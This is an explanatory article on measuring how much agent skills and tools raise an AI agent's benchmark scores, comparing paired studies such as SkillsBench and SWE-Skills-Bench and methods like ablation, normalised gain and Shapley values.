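# Measuring how much skills and tools add to an AI agent: comparing the same model with and without them

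## What an agent's score is made of

An AI agent is a language model running inside software that lets it read files, run programs, search the web and keep going until it has finished a job. Developers compare agents by giving them a set of tasks and counting how many they complete. The resulting percentage depends on the model, the surrounding software and the programs the agent can call, though people tend to read it as a measure of the model alone. Since late 2025, it can also depend on *skills*, which are folders of written instructions, sometimes with scripts and reference files, that an agent can load while it works. The right skill may let an agent pass a task it would otherwise fail. To measure how much such help adds, researchers keep the model fixed, change what it has to work with, and compare the scores.

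### One task and its parts

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SkillsBench*, assembled 87 tasks for measuring how much skills help. One of them asks an agent to identify flood-risk stations from the streamflow data of the US Geological Survey. The hard part is deciding what counts as a flood, since a flow that is routine on one river would be a disaster on another. Hydrologists settle this with a return period: the 100-year flood is the flow that a river has a 1% chance of exceeding in any given year. Few gauges have records long enough to show such rare flows directly. The standard method therefore takes the highest flow of each year, fits a curve known as the Log-Pearson Type III distribution to the logarithms of those peaks, and reads the threshold off the curve:

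log Q(T) = m + K(T) × s

Here Q(T) is the flow with a return period of T years, m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the logged peaks, and K(T) is a factor that depends on T and on how lopsided the distribution is.

The *base model* is the trained language model, whose weights stay fixed throughout an experiment. It can understand the request, write code and use whatever hydrology it learned in training, but by itself it only produces text.

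The *harness*, which some researchers call a scaffold, is the software that runs the model as an agent. *Progressive Disclosure of Agent Skills* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a minimal agent as a model plus a harness. The harness controls when the model is called, prepares the text it receives (its *context*) and processes its output. Claude Code, Codex and OpenHands are well-known examples. In the flood task, the harness passes the instruction to the model, runs the model's code and returns any error messages.

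A *tool* is something the agent can call to act or get information, such as a shell, a search engine or an API. The important tool here is the shell, which lets the agent run Python and fit the curve with a statistics library.

The skill for this task specified the Log-Pearson method, gave the exact library calls and explained how to interpret the parameters. It also named the right data source and described a quirk in reading it. Without the skill, agents tried simple thresholds or fitted the wrong distribution. Li and colleagues tested 18 pairings of model and harness, including GPT-5.5 in Codex and Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code, running each three times with the skill and three times without it. Agents passed 1 of 54 runs (1.9%) without the skill and 37 of 54 (68.5%) with it. The models, harnesses and tools were the same in both conditions.

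A score also depends on who or what marks the work. SkillsBench uses a *verifier* for each task, a program that checks the agent's result and returns a score, and a run passes only if every check succeeds. On a task about earthquakes, one agent found the right event, with the correct position, magnitude and time, and passed seven of eight checks, but it failed the task because the distance it gave to the nearest plate boundary was 8.2% off. Verifiers can also be wrong. Ten days after one set of runs, somebody patched the verifier for a task about 3D scans to accept a second reading of the units, so identical work could have failed before the patch and passed after it.

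### How a skill reaches the model

A skill has no effect until its text enters the model's context, and most harnesses load that text in stages, which developers call progressive disclosure. Agent Skills' *Specification*, the public standard for the format, requires each skill folder to contain a file named SKILL.md. The file starts with a name of up to 64 characters and a description of up to 1,024, followed by free-form instructions. When the agent starts, the harness gives the model only the names and descriptions, which take roughly 100 tokens per skill (a token is a word or a piece of one). If the model selects a skill as relevant, the harness loads the full text, which the standard recommends keeping under 5,000 tokens. Other files in the folder are loaded only when the task requires them.

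Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025), which introduced the Agent Skills format, gives an example involving a PDF form. The model's context initially contains the general instructions, the name and description of every installed skill, and the user's request. The model uses the shell to read the PDF skill's main file, which mentions a second file about filling in forms. It reads that file too, then starts the task. The skill's folder also has a Python script for extracting form fields, which the model can run without reading the code.

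So the agent has to choose which skills to use, and it can choose wrongly. SkillsBench deliberately leaves this choice to the agent by never mentioning in its task instructions which skills to use. Zhang and colleagues tested this step separately. They hid a random code in the body of each skill and asked for the code belonging to a given subject, so an agent could answer correctly only if the right skill was in its context. With 50 skills in the library and all their texts loaded at once, the small open model Qwen3-14B succeeded in 13% of runs. Loading in stages raised this to 72%. With 100 skills, the all-at-once prompt no longer fitted into the context and all of those runs crashed, while staged loading succeeded every time. Staged loading did better with 100 skills than with 50, which is odd, but the test had only 24 distinct questions, so the particular decoy skills may explain it. The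 models were also small by 2026 standards.

Staged loading also has a scaling problem. *SkillBrowser* (2026) reports an experiment in which the agent loaded the skill it needed less often as the number of descriptions on display increased. The task, the model and the required skill stayed the same.

The wording around the list probably matters as well. *Skill Retrieval Augmentation for Agentic AI* (2026) uses a prompt which states that skills "often contain critical details that general knowledge may miss". The prompt then gives a numbered list of skill names with one-line descriptions, and a command for loading any of them. Without that encouragement, the same model might load fewer skills from the same library, in which case part of a skill's apparent value is due to how the harness was written.

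### Skills, tools, prompts and documents

Each of these can change what an agent accomplishes, and if an experiment doesn't separate them, researchers will credit the wrong one. The flood task shows how they differ.

| Kind of help | Example in the flood task | When it enters the context |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The request to identify flood-risk stations | At the start of the run |
| Retrieved document | A page about past floods on one river | When a search returns it |
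| Tool | The shell that runs the Python code | Its description at the start, its output after each call |
| Skill | Instructions for estimating return periods | Name and description at the start, full text when the model loads it |

A tool lets an agent perform an operation, and a skill provides guidance on when and how to use the tool. *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a search tool gives no guidance on when searching is better than relying on memory, and that a code interpreter gives none on how to check its output. *SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares a tool to a single system call and a skill to a library routine that combines many such calls.

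A skill differs from a prompt more in reuse than in content. Anthropic's *Skills explained* (2025) treats a prompt as an instruction for one conversation, and advises people who keep retyping the same prompt to turn it into a skill. Once loaded, though, a skill is text in the context like any other. Li and colleagues distinguish skills from retrieved documents because documents supply facts and skills supply procedure. That distinction works for most cases, but the file format does not enforce it. For example, *Knowledge-as-Skill* (2026) puts a factual knowledge base into the same kind of folder as a skill.

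Scripts blur the boundary between skills and tools, and this is the more troublesome overlap for measurement. Anthropic says the model can execute the code in a skill "as tools". A skill with a working script is partly a tool, so adding it gives an agent both know-how and finished software. The share of skills with scripts varies by collection. *Scientific Agent Skills* (2026), a library for research agents, has files in a scripts folder in 105 of its 163 skills, although some of those files are schemas rather than programs. Skills collected more widely are often simpler. Of the 767,430 skill folders that Li and colleagues managed to download, 59.9% held a single file.

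A skill can also restrict an agent's tools. *Community HydroAgent* (2026) describes a flood-forecasting system in which each skill's metadata limits which tools the agent may use while that skill is active. Running such an agent without its skills would therefore change both its instructions and the tools available to it.

### Equipment that changes after the test

Testers can no longer safely assume that a list of an agent's equipment will stay accurate, because agents and their users can now find and install skills from large public collections called *registries*. Li and colleagues counted 2,014,000 skills in a 2026 snapshot, up from about 37,000 in one they took that January. On the busiest day, 7 April, people added 33,692. The total may be too high, because the count removed duplicates within each source but not between sources, so a skill that appears both on GitHub and in a marketplace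 can count twice.

Individual registries are smaller, and estimates of their size go out of date quickly. Zhou and colleagues list more than 700,000 skills for SkillsMP, 90,000 for skills.sh and 40,000 for ClawHub, the registry of the OpenClaw agent. *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found 76,780 records on ClawHub by 20 August 2026. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) reports that ClawHub's visible stock nearly doubled in 91 days in the first half of the year.

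Much of this material is of little use. Cheng and colleagues began with 124,425 records from ClawHub and a second site, dropped those that were incomplete, had fewer than 100 downloads, were not in English or duplicated another, and kept 37,596. That still leaves tens of thousands of skills an agent could use, and the supply keeps changing. For example, the registry skills.sh has an entry, *open-meteo-flood-fetch* (2026), with a script that downloads daily river discharge for a chosen place and period. The registry first recorded it on 21 March 2026, so an agent searching there for help with floods could have found it on 22 March but not on 20 March, even with the same model and harness. The skill might not have helped, though, because its commands fetch and check river data, and the agents that failed the SkillsBench task mostly went wrong on the statistics.

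### Taking parts away

The usual way to learn what a component contributes is *ablation*: remove it, leave everything else alone, and see how much performance drops. For skills, write P(M, H, T, S) for the pass rate of model M in harness H with tools T and skills S. The *uplift* from the skills is then

uplift = P(M, H, T, S) − P(M, H, T, no skills)

in percentage points. Cheng and colleagues define a skill's usefulness in just this way, on the same tasks and with the same model and harness. M, H and T appear in both terms, so the result belongs to a particular combination and need not hold for another. What the experiment varies, moreover, is access. If the model never opens the skill, that run still counts in the condition with skills, and it pulls the uplift towards zero.

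Researchers call each condition of such an experiment an *arm*. Three of them matter most here:

- With no outside help, the agent gets the task and no skills. It keeps its harness and usually its tools, so even this baseline is not the score of a bare model.
- With a curated set, the agent also gets skills that a person has picked as relevant to the task. The uplift shows what good instructions are worth once somebody has already found them.
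- With open registry access, the agent has to search for skills itself. The result now includes its skill at searching and the quality of whatever the registry holds that day.

Some studies fall in between. Cheng and colleagues retrieved five candidate skills from a marketplace for each of 23 tasks and gave them to the agents for testing. This setup includes the uneven quality of public skills but doesn't require the agent to find them. Other studies add an arm in which the model writes a skill for itself before attempting the task.

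The uplift from a skill depends partly on the model's own abilities, even though the weights are the same in every arm, because the model has to notice the skill, understand it and carry it out. In SkillsBench, with OpenHands as the harness both times, the same skills raised the pass rate of GLM 5.1 by 25.7 percentage points and that of Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite by 4.1. A skill may also contain expertise that did not come from the model, or even the answer to the particular test task, which would be *leakage*. The 37 successful runs on the flood task relied on a method that hydrologists had already established, a contributor who wrote it down in usable form, and models that could follow it, so it is unclear whose capability the gain measures.

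## Comparing the same agent with and without skills

In a *paired comparison*, testers measure uplift by running the same agent on the same tasks with and without skills. Two large studies from 2026 used this design, and one found an average gain of 16.6 percentage points while the other found 0.3. Both can be right, because they chose their tasks and skills differently.

### What has to stay the same

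SkillsBench shows the procedure at its simplest. For each task and each pairing of model and harness, the testers do the following:

1. Build a fresh container, which is a sealed workspace holding the task's files and software at fixed versions.
2. Start the agent and give it the task's instruction.
3. Let it work until it submits a result.
4. Run the verifier, record the score and delete the container.
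5. Repeat until there are three runs without the skills folder and three with it.

The skills folder should be the only difference between the two arms. In BenchFlow's public release, *SkillsBench v1.1*, the commands for the two arms differ only in the setting that turns skills on and the path to the folder.

In practice, the two arms can differ in more than the skill. *SkillBuffBench* (Dong, Wei and colleagues, November 2026), a design with no results yet, lists things to hold constant: the exact model version, the sampling settings (which control how randomly the model chooses its words), the limits on output, time, tokens and agent rounds, the tool versions, the order of the tasks and the verifier. If a developer updated the model between the two arms, for example, the measured effect of the skill would include the effect of the update.

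Memory is a less obvious problem. Many harnesses save notes from one session and load them into the next. If an agent running without the skill can read notes from an earlier run that had it, the baseline includes some of the skill's help. Dong and colleagues therefore start every run of their main comparison in a new workspace, with no history, cache or anything else carried over from other runs.

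An agent can use different amounts of tokens and money with and without skills, even when the limits are the same. In SkillsBench, Gemini 3.1 Pro in OpenHands used about 1.8 million tokens per run without skills and 4.0 million with them. Claude Opus 4.7 in the same harness used 1.8 million without skills and 1.1 million with them, and its cost per run fell from $10.99 to $6.37. The comparison therefore measures what skills add under the same spending limit, and the actual cost can rise or fall when performance improves.

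The reason for pairing is that tasks differ enormously in difficulty. Let b(t) be the agent's average score on task t without skills and w(t) its average with them. With N tasks, the uplift is

uplift = (1/N) × Σ [w(t) − b(t)]

When agents run each task both with and without skills, the task's difficulty affects both scores and cancels when one is subtracted from the other. If the tasks differ between the two conditions, skills can look harmful even when they help. Suppose a tester had given agents skills on SkillsBench's finance tasks and withheld them on its natural science tasks. The scores would have been 33.3% with skills and 42.0% without, even though skills raised the score by 14.2 points in finance and 28.8 points in natural science.

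Pairing does not remove chance variation between runs. Li and colleagues set the models' sampling to its least random setting but still warn that containers do not make runs perfectly repeatable. This is one reason to run each task several times.

### Uplift and normalised gain

Uplift has an obvious weakness as a yardstick. An agent that already passes 90% of tasks can gain at most 10 points, while one that passes 10% can gain up to 90. Li and colleagues therefore also report *normalised gain*, a measure from physics education that Hake used in 1998 to compare results on mechanics tests. It divides the uplift by the room left above the baseline:

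g = (with − without) / (1 − without)

Both scores are fractions between 0 and 1. A g of 25% means skills closed a quarter of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score.

Two rows from SkillsBench, both with OpenHands as the harness, show how much the choice of measure matters.

| | GPT-5.5 | MiniMax M2.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate without skills | 51.5% | 18.1% |
| Pass rate with skills | 67.3% | 34.9% |
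| Uplift | 15.8 points | 16.8 points |
| Room above the baseline | 48.5 points | 81.9 points |
| Normalised gain | 15.8 / 48.5 = 32.6% | 16.8 / 81.9 = 20.5% |
| Ratio of the two pass rates | 1.31 | 1.93 |

The uplifts are almost equal. The stronger model has the higher normalised gain, because skills eliminated about a third of its failures, compared with a fifth of the weaker model's. But the weaker model has the higher ratio, because its pass rate nearly doubled. So someone could use the same two rows to argue that skills mainly help strong models, mainly help weak ones, or help both about equally.

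None of these is the true measure, and g has its own problems. When the baseline is close to 100%, g makes small changes look large. A rise from 96% to 98%, for example, is a normalised gain of 50%. It also treats losses differently from gains, because it can't exceed 100% but can fall below −100%. Finally, it counts every baseline failure as one that skills might have prevented, although agents failed some SkillsBench tasks even with skills. For these reasons, Li and colleagues recommend reading g together with the uplift. Reports should also include the baseline, so that readers can calculate the other measures.

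### When an expert matches the skill to the task

SkillsBench's 142 contributors submitted 400 tasks, each with its own skills and verifier, and reviewers accepted 87. The contributors estimated that a human specialist working without AI would need less than an hour for 6 of the accepted tasks, one to four hours for 53, and more than four hours for the other 28.

Li and colleagues tested 18 pairings of model and harness: 15 models in OpenHands, plus GPT-5.5 in Codex, Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code and Gemini 3.1 Pro in Gemini CLI. Each pairing attempted 87 tasks three times with skills and three times without, for a total of 9,396 runs. The average score rose from 33.9% without skills to 50.5% with them, an uplift of 16.6 points and a mean normalised gain of 25.5%. These averages include some partial credit. The share of runs that solved the task completely rose from 31.3% to 47.7%, an uplift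 of 16.4 points. Many summaries still quote a February 2026 version of the study, which had 84 tasks and an uplift of 16.2 points.

All 18 pairings improved with skills, by 4.1 to 25.7 points. Pairings with similarly high baselines could gain very different amounts. Gemini 3.5 Flash in OpenHands started at 41.1% and gained 7.1 points, while Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code started at 43.0% and gained 18.2.

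The results also varied by field:

| Field | Uplift (points) | Without skills | With skills | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural science | +28.8 | 42.0% | 70.8% | 14 |
| Media and content production | +24.1 | 23.3% | 47.4% | 5 |
| Cybersecurity | +18.9 | 29.5% | 48.4% | 7 |
| Industrial and physical systems | +15.7 | 23.9% | 39.6% | 14 |
| Finance and economics | +14.2 | 19.1% | 33.3% | 9 |
| Office work | +12.6 | 40.5% | 53.0% | 14 |
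| Software engineering | +11.6 | 37.6% | 49.2% | 16 |
| Mathematics and operations research | +9.7 | 45.7% | 55.4% | 8 |

Li and colleagues suggest that skills help most where the required procedures are rare in the models' training data, and least where models have already seen plenty of examples. The results fit that explanation, and room to improve doesn't fully explain them, since finance had the lowest baseline but a below-average uplift. But the groups of tasks are small. The software engineering figure depends heavily on one task, about replaying a cache for a language model, where the pass rate rose from 1.9% to 94.4%. The average uplift for the other 15 tasks is about 6 points, compared with 11.6 for all 16.

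Across SkillsBench as a whole, too, a few skills add far more than the headline figure suggests, and a typical skill adds much less. On the ten tasks that benefited most, skills raised the pass rate by an average of 67 percentage points. Those ten account for 46% of the total uplift, and the other 77 tasks gained an average of about 10 points each. The ten include the flood task and two tasks that no agent passed without skills, one on detecting network intrusions (81.5% with skills) and one on reading hedge funds' filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (68.5%). In these cases the agent lacked something specific, such as a method, a data source or a file format, and the skill supplied it.

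On 13 tasks, the agents did worse with skills. Li and colleagues read the records of these runs and found three recurring problems:

- Some skills recommended an elaborate method where a simple one would have worked. This happened on a task about adaptive cruise control, where the score fell by 5.6 points.
- Some replaced a better approach that the agent would have taken by default. On a task about scheduling exams, the score fell by 7.4 points.
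- Some sent the agent to a framework or solver that it could not debug. On a task about writing detection rules for Suricata, a network security program, the score also fell by 7.4 points.

These explanations are plausible, but the losses are so small that some of these skills may have done no harm. Each task had 54 runs per arm, so the largest fall in the benchmark, 7.4 points, amounts to four fewer successful runs. A fall of 1.9 points, which occurred on at least two of the 13 tasks, amounts to one fewer.

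The amount of text may matter too. Scores rose by 18.0 points on tasks with one skill and 19.0 on those with two or three, but only 10.1 on those with four or more. On the five tasks with the longest instructions, they rose by 0.7. Li and colleagues conclude that short, focused skills work better than exhaustive ones. This advice is sensible, but the evidence for it is weak because they compared results across different tasks. A stronger test would give the same agent a short and a long skill for the same task.

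The overall size of the effect has been similar on newer models. Vals AI, a company that evaluates models, has run the benchmark, again with three runs per arm. Its results of 19 November 2026 chart uplifts of 17.6 to 25.4 points for ten models in OpenHands, including Gemini 3.7 Flash (+21.0) and Grok 4.6 (+17.6). Uplifts for individual models are less stable. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained 21.2 points in Vals AI's test and 13.6 in the original. The chart leaves out 26 of the 36 entries on the company's leaderboard, so the full range could be wider. Vals AI used the same tasks and skills, so its results can't show whether the tasks were a fair sample.

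### Starting from published skills

A person browsing a registry instead wants to know whether a particular skill is worth installing. Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) started from this question in *SWE-Skills-Bench*. They selected 98 public software engineering skills from the category leaderboards of a skills marketplace, leaving out those whose results would be a matter of taste and those whose code would take too many resources to set up. They paired each skill with a real GitHub project, fixed at one version.

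A language model then received the text of each skill and information about the project, and wrote ten requirements that would exercise different parts of the skill. It was instructed not to give away the skill's methods. A second prompt turned each requirement into a set of automatic tests. Four agents attempted each of the 980 requirements once with the skill and once without, for a total of 3,920 pairs of runs. The agents were Codex with GPT-5.4-mini, Codex with Kimi K2.6, Claude Code with Kimi K2.6, and Claude Code with Claude Haiku 4.5. The score for a run was the percentage of tests it passed.

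The average score was 76.59% without the skills and 76.93% with them, a gain of 0.34 points. None of the four agents changed by as much as one point, and one got slightly worse. In 69% of pairs, the two runs had identical test results. Han and colleagues found no consistent effect for 92 of the 98 skills, while four helped and two did harm. Each skill had only ten requirements, so some of the 92 could easily have had modest effects that went undetected.

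The viper-configuration skill was the most helpful of the four. It covers Viper, a library that programs written in Go use to read their settings. The skill raised the average score from 59.6% to 77.3%, with gains for all four agents and on nine of the ten requirements. All 40 runs with the skill used the library, compared with 20 of the 40 without it. In most of the other 20, the agents wrote their own code for loading settings, which passed their own tests but failed the verifier's, for example by applying settings in the wrong order of priority. In one case the score rose from 26.7% to 93.3%. The skill may have had an unfair advantage, because the requirements came from its own text and were based on using the Viper library. Han and colleagues acknowledge that their tests may favour particular implementations.

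The worst result came from asyncio-patterns, a skill about writing Python programs that handle many operations at once. It lowered the average score from 83.2% to 66.2%, and all four agents lost at least 16 points. (The normalised gain is −101%, which shows why that measure is unsuitable for losses.) Han and colleagues attribute the drop to broad guidance that didn't fit the tasks well. They explain in more detail how another skill did harm: github-actions-templates, which contains ready-made files for automating work on GitHub. The task asked for four such files in a folder called "ci". Without the skill, Claude Haiku 4.5 put them there and passed all 16 tests. With the skill, it put them in the folder used in the template, where the tests could not find them, and failed 14 of the 16.

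This kind of mistake was fairly common among the worst results. In 39 of the 118 pairs that scored at least 50 points lower with the skill, the verifier reported that a required file was missing or in the wrong place. Even an accurate and relevant skill can lower the score if the agent follows the skill's example instead of the user's instructions.

### Why the averages are so far apart

Some explanations for the gap between 16.6 and 0.3 points can be ruled out, or nearly so.

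Agents in SWE-Skills-Bench started at 76.6%, compared with 33.9% in SkillsBench, which left them less room to improve but doesn't fully explain why they gained less from skills. Normalised gain, which adjusts for the starting score, was about 1.5% in SWE-Skills-Bench and 25.5% in SkillsBench. In 1,398 pairs of runs with and without a skill, both runs failed some of the tests and the skill made no difference.

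*Different models.* Two of the models appear in both studies. In SkillsBench, GPT-5.4 Mini gained 11.5 points and Kimi K2.6 gained 20.6, both in the OpenHands harness. In SWE-Skills-Bench, GPT-5.4 Mini gained 0.8 points in Codex, while Kimi K2.6 lost 0.3 in Codex and gained 0.6 in Claude Code. The harnesses differed, but their effect would have to be implausibly large to explain the gap between the two studies.

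Skills that the agent never opened would lead us to expect the opposite result. Han and colleagues loaded the full skill into the agent's context at the start of every run with skills. In SkillsBench, the agent had to decide whether to open a task's skill, and it did so in only about 73% of runs.

When an agent fixes its last remaining error, the percentage of tests passed rises less than an all-or-nothing score would. This difference in scoring could shrink some gains in SWE-Skills-Bench, but it can't explain the 69% of pairs in which the test results did not change.

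The studies differ a great deal in how they choose tasks and skills. SkillsBench's reviewers ran agents with and without the skills before accepting a task, and rejected tasks that showed "no measurable separation" between the two. They also wanted tasks that were significantly easier with skills. This makes sense for a benchmark meant to reveal how well agents use skills, since a task on which skills make no difference provides little information about that. But it also raises the average uplift. If skills add 30 points on half of 100 candidate tasks and nothing on the rest, the average uplift is 15 points. Removing the tasks with no effect raises it to 30, even though no agent has improved and all the measurements are correct.

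Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Evolving to Match Capabilities* that skills gave every model only a small gain across 607 tasks. But on 103 task-skill pairs, chosen partly because the skill had a large effect, GPT-5.6-luna and Claude Opus 5 gained 29.2 points on average.

The skills in SkillsBench were also better than most. Li and colleagues rated skills on a 12-point scale for completeness, clarity, specificity and examples. Skills across public collections averaged 6.2. The benchmark's skills came from the top quarter and averaged 10.1. Li and colleagues describe the result as an optimistic scenario.

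The skills probably also fit the tasks more closely than they would in ordinary use. Li and colleagues say that contributors drew on public skills or their own earlier experience, independently of the benchmark. *SkillsBench Review*, an essay about the February version, disputes how independent this was. In every case it examined, the same person had submitted both the task and the skill. The skill for the hedge fund task included a script for comparing holdings between the second and third quarters of 2025, the two quarters that the task asked about. The skill didn't contain the answer, but few users will find a public skill that suits their problem so exactly. The essay concludes that the average may be an upper bound.

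SWE-Skills-Bench also has selection effects, and they don't all bias the results in the same direction. Han and colleagues chose skills from leaderboards, so these were probably better known than most. Deriving the requirements from the skills should also have made the skills look more useful, which makes the near-zero average more striking. But the requirements were very detailed. The prompt called for documents that specified what to build, where to make the changes and what would count as finished. One example lists the source files to modify and the operations to support. Developers often give agents much vaguer requests, and a skill might add more when it fills in missing details.

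The subject of the tasks also matters. Models have seen so much code and programming advice that a skill explaining a popular library may repeat what they already know. The SkillsBench results are consistent with this, with a below-average uplift of 11.6 points in software engineering. But 11.6 is still much higher than 0.3. If the two sets of software tasks are roughly comparable, which is uncertain, the subject explains less of the gap than the choice of tasks and skills does. Nobody has yet properly separated the two effects. One way would be to run the tasks that SkillsBench's reviewers rejected for showing no difference and include them in the average.

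*Evaluating Skills, Not Just Agents* (2026) falls between the other two studies. Across 947 paired cases using production skills, accuracy rose from 63.3% without the skills to 77.6% with them, a gain of 14.3 points. The paper's headline gain is 21.3 points, but this is on a composite score that also counts whether the agent read the expected skill and followed its workflow. An agent without the skill can hardly do well on that part, so some of the composite gain comes from how the score is defined. The accuracy gain is therefore the better figure to compare with the other studies.

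Each average therefore answers a question about its own population:

| Study | Average uplift | What it is an average over |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 16.6 points in pass rate | Expert-written tasks in eight fields, each with well-made skills to match, after reviewers removed tasks on which skills made no visible difference |
| Han and colleagues | 0.3 points in tests passed | Public software engineering skills from marketplace leaderboards, on detailed requirements that a model derived from each skill |
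| *Evaluating Skills, Not Just Agents* | 14.3 points in accuracy | Test cases for production skills |

A company deciding whether to commission a skill for a specialised job that its agents keep failing should look mainly at the first row. The second row is more relevant to a programmer thinking of installing a popular skill about a well-known library, and it suggests the skill will probably change very little.

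Neither figure predicts how much skills would help in everyday work. Han and colleagues point out that their requirements test what each skill claims to do, and don't reflect the mix of requests that engineers make. Similarly, *SkillsBench Review* notes that SkillsBench gives a task that comes up once a year the same weight as one that comes up every day. It adds that requiring automatic verifiers excludes work that depends on judgement, such as assessing whether a non-compete clause is enforceable. These averages therefore don't show whether skills help with that kind of work a lot or hardly at all.

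## Separating the effect of tools from the effect of skills

In most skill benchmarks, the agents tested without skills still have tools. The gain of 66.6 points on the flood task therefore shows how much the instructions helped agents that could already run Python. It doesn't show how much the same instructions would help agents without a shell, or how much of the final score depends on the shell. Measuring either requires an experiment that varies tools as well as skills.

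### What "no skills" leaves in place

Dong and colleagues give the agent in their no-skill arm the harness's default capabilities and the task's toolset. Yang and colleagues use the same task environment in both arms, which differ only in whether the agent has the skill. These designs isolate the effect of skills, but only for an agent that already has tools.

*FinSkillBench* (Bek, Bok and Sun, 2026) instead compared agents that had both curated skills and finance tools with agents that had neither. It tested nine models on investment management jobs, such as building a portfolio or estimating losses in a market crash. Excluding one model that scored zero throughout, the mean score rose from 36.6% without skills to 52.8% with them, a gain of 16.2 points. (The match with the superseded SkillsBench figure is a coincidence.) The skill packages also contained working scripts, so the gain is the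 combined effect of instructions and software.

The software probably accounts for much of the improvement. On unconstrained portfolio optimisation, where the package included a tested solver, the mean score rose from 24.7% to 71.9%. On extracting standard figures from company filings, which agents could already do with a general query tool, it went from 68.1% to 67.8%. The scripts also avoided copying errors that instructions alone might not have prevented. When a model copies a table of 900 numbers into a tool call, the last few digits tend to change, which is enough to change the best portfolio. The scripts received the numbers directly, at full precision.

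Bek and colleagues argue that giving the no-skill agents the same solvers would have confounded the comparison. That is reasonable if "skill" means the whole package, including the solvers, but to measure what the instructions alone add, both arms should have the solvers. They acknowledge that separating the effect of the instructions from that of the solvers would take four arms, and leave this to future work.

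An agent that has tools but fails to find them can behave much like an agent without any. *ClawsBench* (Li, Choe and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on simulated email, calendar, document and messaging services. The commands for these services were available in every arm, but without written guidance, 39% to 65% of runs ended within three steps, and the six models completed between 0% and 8% of ordinary tasks in the OpenClaw harness. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, for instance, replied that it had no access to the user's email.

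### The two-by-two design

The four-arm experiment is known as a *two-by-two design*, because it combines two settings for tools with two settings for skills. The pass rates in this example are invented:

| | Without skills | With skills | Effect of skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without tools | 20% | 25% | +5 points |
| With tools | 50% | 70% | +20 points |
| Effect of tools | +30 points | +45 points | |

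The effect of a skill depends on what the agent already has. Suppose one team installs skills and then tools, while another installs tools and then skills. Both end up with the same agent, which scores 70%, but the first team finds that skills add 5 points and the second finds that they add 20. Both results are correct, because only the second team measured the skills on an agent that already had the tools.

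The *interaction* measures this dependence. It is the amount by which the joint effect differs from the sum of the separate effects:

interaction = P(both) − P(tools only) − P(skills only) + P(neither)

= 70 − 50 − 25 + 20 = 15 points

Tools alone add 30 points and skills alone add 5, but together they add 50. The 15 points beyond the sum of 35 appear only when the agent has both, so they can't be attributed to either one.

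A positive interaction is what one would expect when a skill explains how to use a tool. The library calls in the flood skill, for example, are of little use to an agent that can't run them. *ScienceCUA* (2026) describes a similar case, although it combines skills with reference documents instead of tools. The agent had five turns to complete a calculation in KAlgebra, a mathematics program:

- With only the reference, it used up its turns looking for the way to load a script.
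- With only the skill, it loaded the script but left the answer as an unevaluated formula.
- With both, it loaded the script, found the right function, corrected an intermediate result and finished.

Many experiments cover only part of the design. For example, *EvoTER* (2026) kept a robot agent's skill library fixed and removed tools. Across ten simulated tasks with five trials each, the success rate fell from 92% to 50% without the perception tools and to 40% without the planning tools. But the agent had developed its skills while using those tools, so removing a tool may also have made some skills useless. *EvoTER* didn't test the agent without skills, so its results can't separate the effect of losing those skills from the tools' own contribution.

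*MCP-Persona* (2026) varied skills and tools in separate experiments. Skills tended to improve performance, and so did offering the agent fewer irrelevant tools. The experiments don't show whether a good skill would make up for having many irrelevant tools, because that would require varying skills and tools together.

ClawsBench does include complete two-by-two experiments, but the second factor is a prompt with ten general rules for office work, not a set of tools. These are the success rates in OpenClaw:

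| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0% | 0% |
| Prompt only | 58% | 26% |
| Skills only | 58% | 22% |
| Both | 56% | 39% |
| Interaction | −60 points | −9 points |

Sonnet did as well with either text alone as with both. Flash-Lite benefited from having both, and the interaction between their effects was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Li, Choe and colleagues suggest that Sonnet had reached the limit set by the difficulty of the tasks. Another possible explanation is that the prompt names the commands for handling mail and documents, so Sonnet could have learned from either text that it had tools.

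### Dividing the joint gain

Ablation gives misleading totals when parts interact. In the invented example, removing the skills from the full agent lowers the score by 20 points, and removing the tools lowers it by 45. These drops total 65 points, more than the actual gain of 50, because both include the interaction. For Sonnet in ClawsBench, the total is too low. Removing either text from the full agent doesn't lower the score, so ablation attributes none of the gain to either, although together they raised the score by 56 points.

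*What Is a Skill Worth?* (2026) reports two errors that arise from measuring the parts of a skill by removing them one at a time. In skills built with a known structure, this method gave a redundant pair of parts no credit and counted the value of a complementary pair twice. The paper also reports a redundant pair in a real spreadsheet skill, where removing either part alone barely affected the score but removing both clearly lowered it.

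The *Shapley value* avoids this problem. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way to divide the proceeds of a joint effort among the participants. A part's Shapley value is its average contribution over all the orders in which one could add the parts. With two parts there are two orders:

- Tools first: tools add 30 points, then skills add 20.
- Skills first: skills add 5 points, then tools add 45.

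The averages are

skills: (20 + 5) / 2 = 12.5 points

tools: (30 + 45) / 2 = 37.5 points

With two parts, each gets its separate effect plus half of the interaction. Skills get 5 + 7.5 = 12.5 points and tools get 30 + 7.5 = 37.5 points, which add up to the full gain of 50 points. The same calculation gives Sonnet's skills and prompt 28 points each.

For any number of parts n, the value of part i is

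φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

Here S runs over every combination of the other parts, |S| is the number of parts in S, and v is the score. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the parts in S come before i. An exact calculation needs a score for each of the 2ⁿ combinations, so each extra part doubles the number of arms.

The credits assigned by the Shapley value add up to the total gain and don't depend on the order in which skills and tools are added. But splitting the interaction equally is a convention about fairness, and no experiment could show that 12.5 points is the true contribution of the skills. The Shapley value also doesn't predict the result of any particular change. Someone who removes the skills from the finished agent should expect to lose 20 points, not 12.5.

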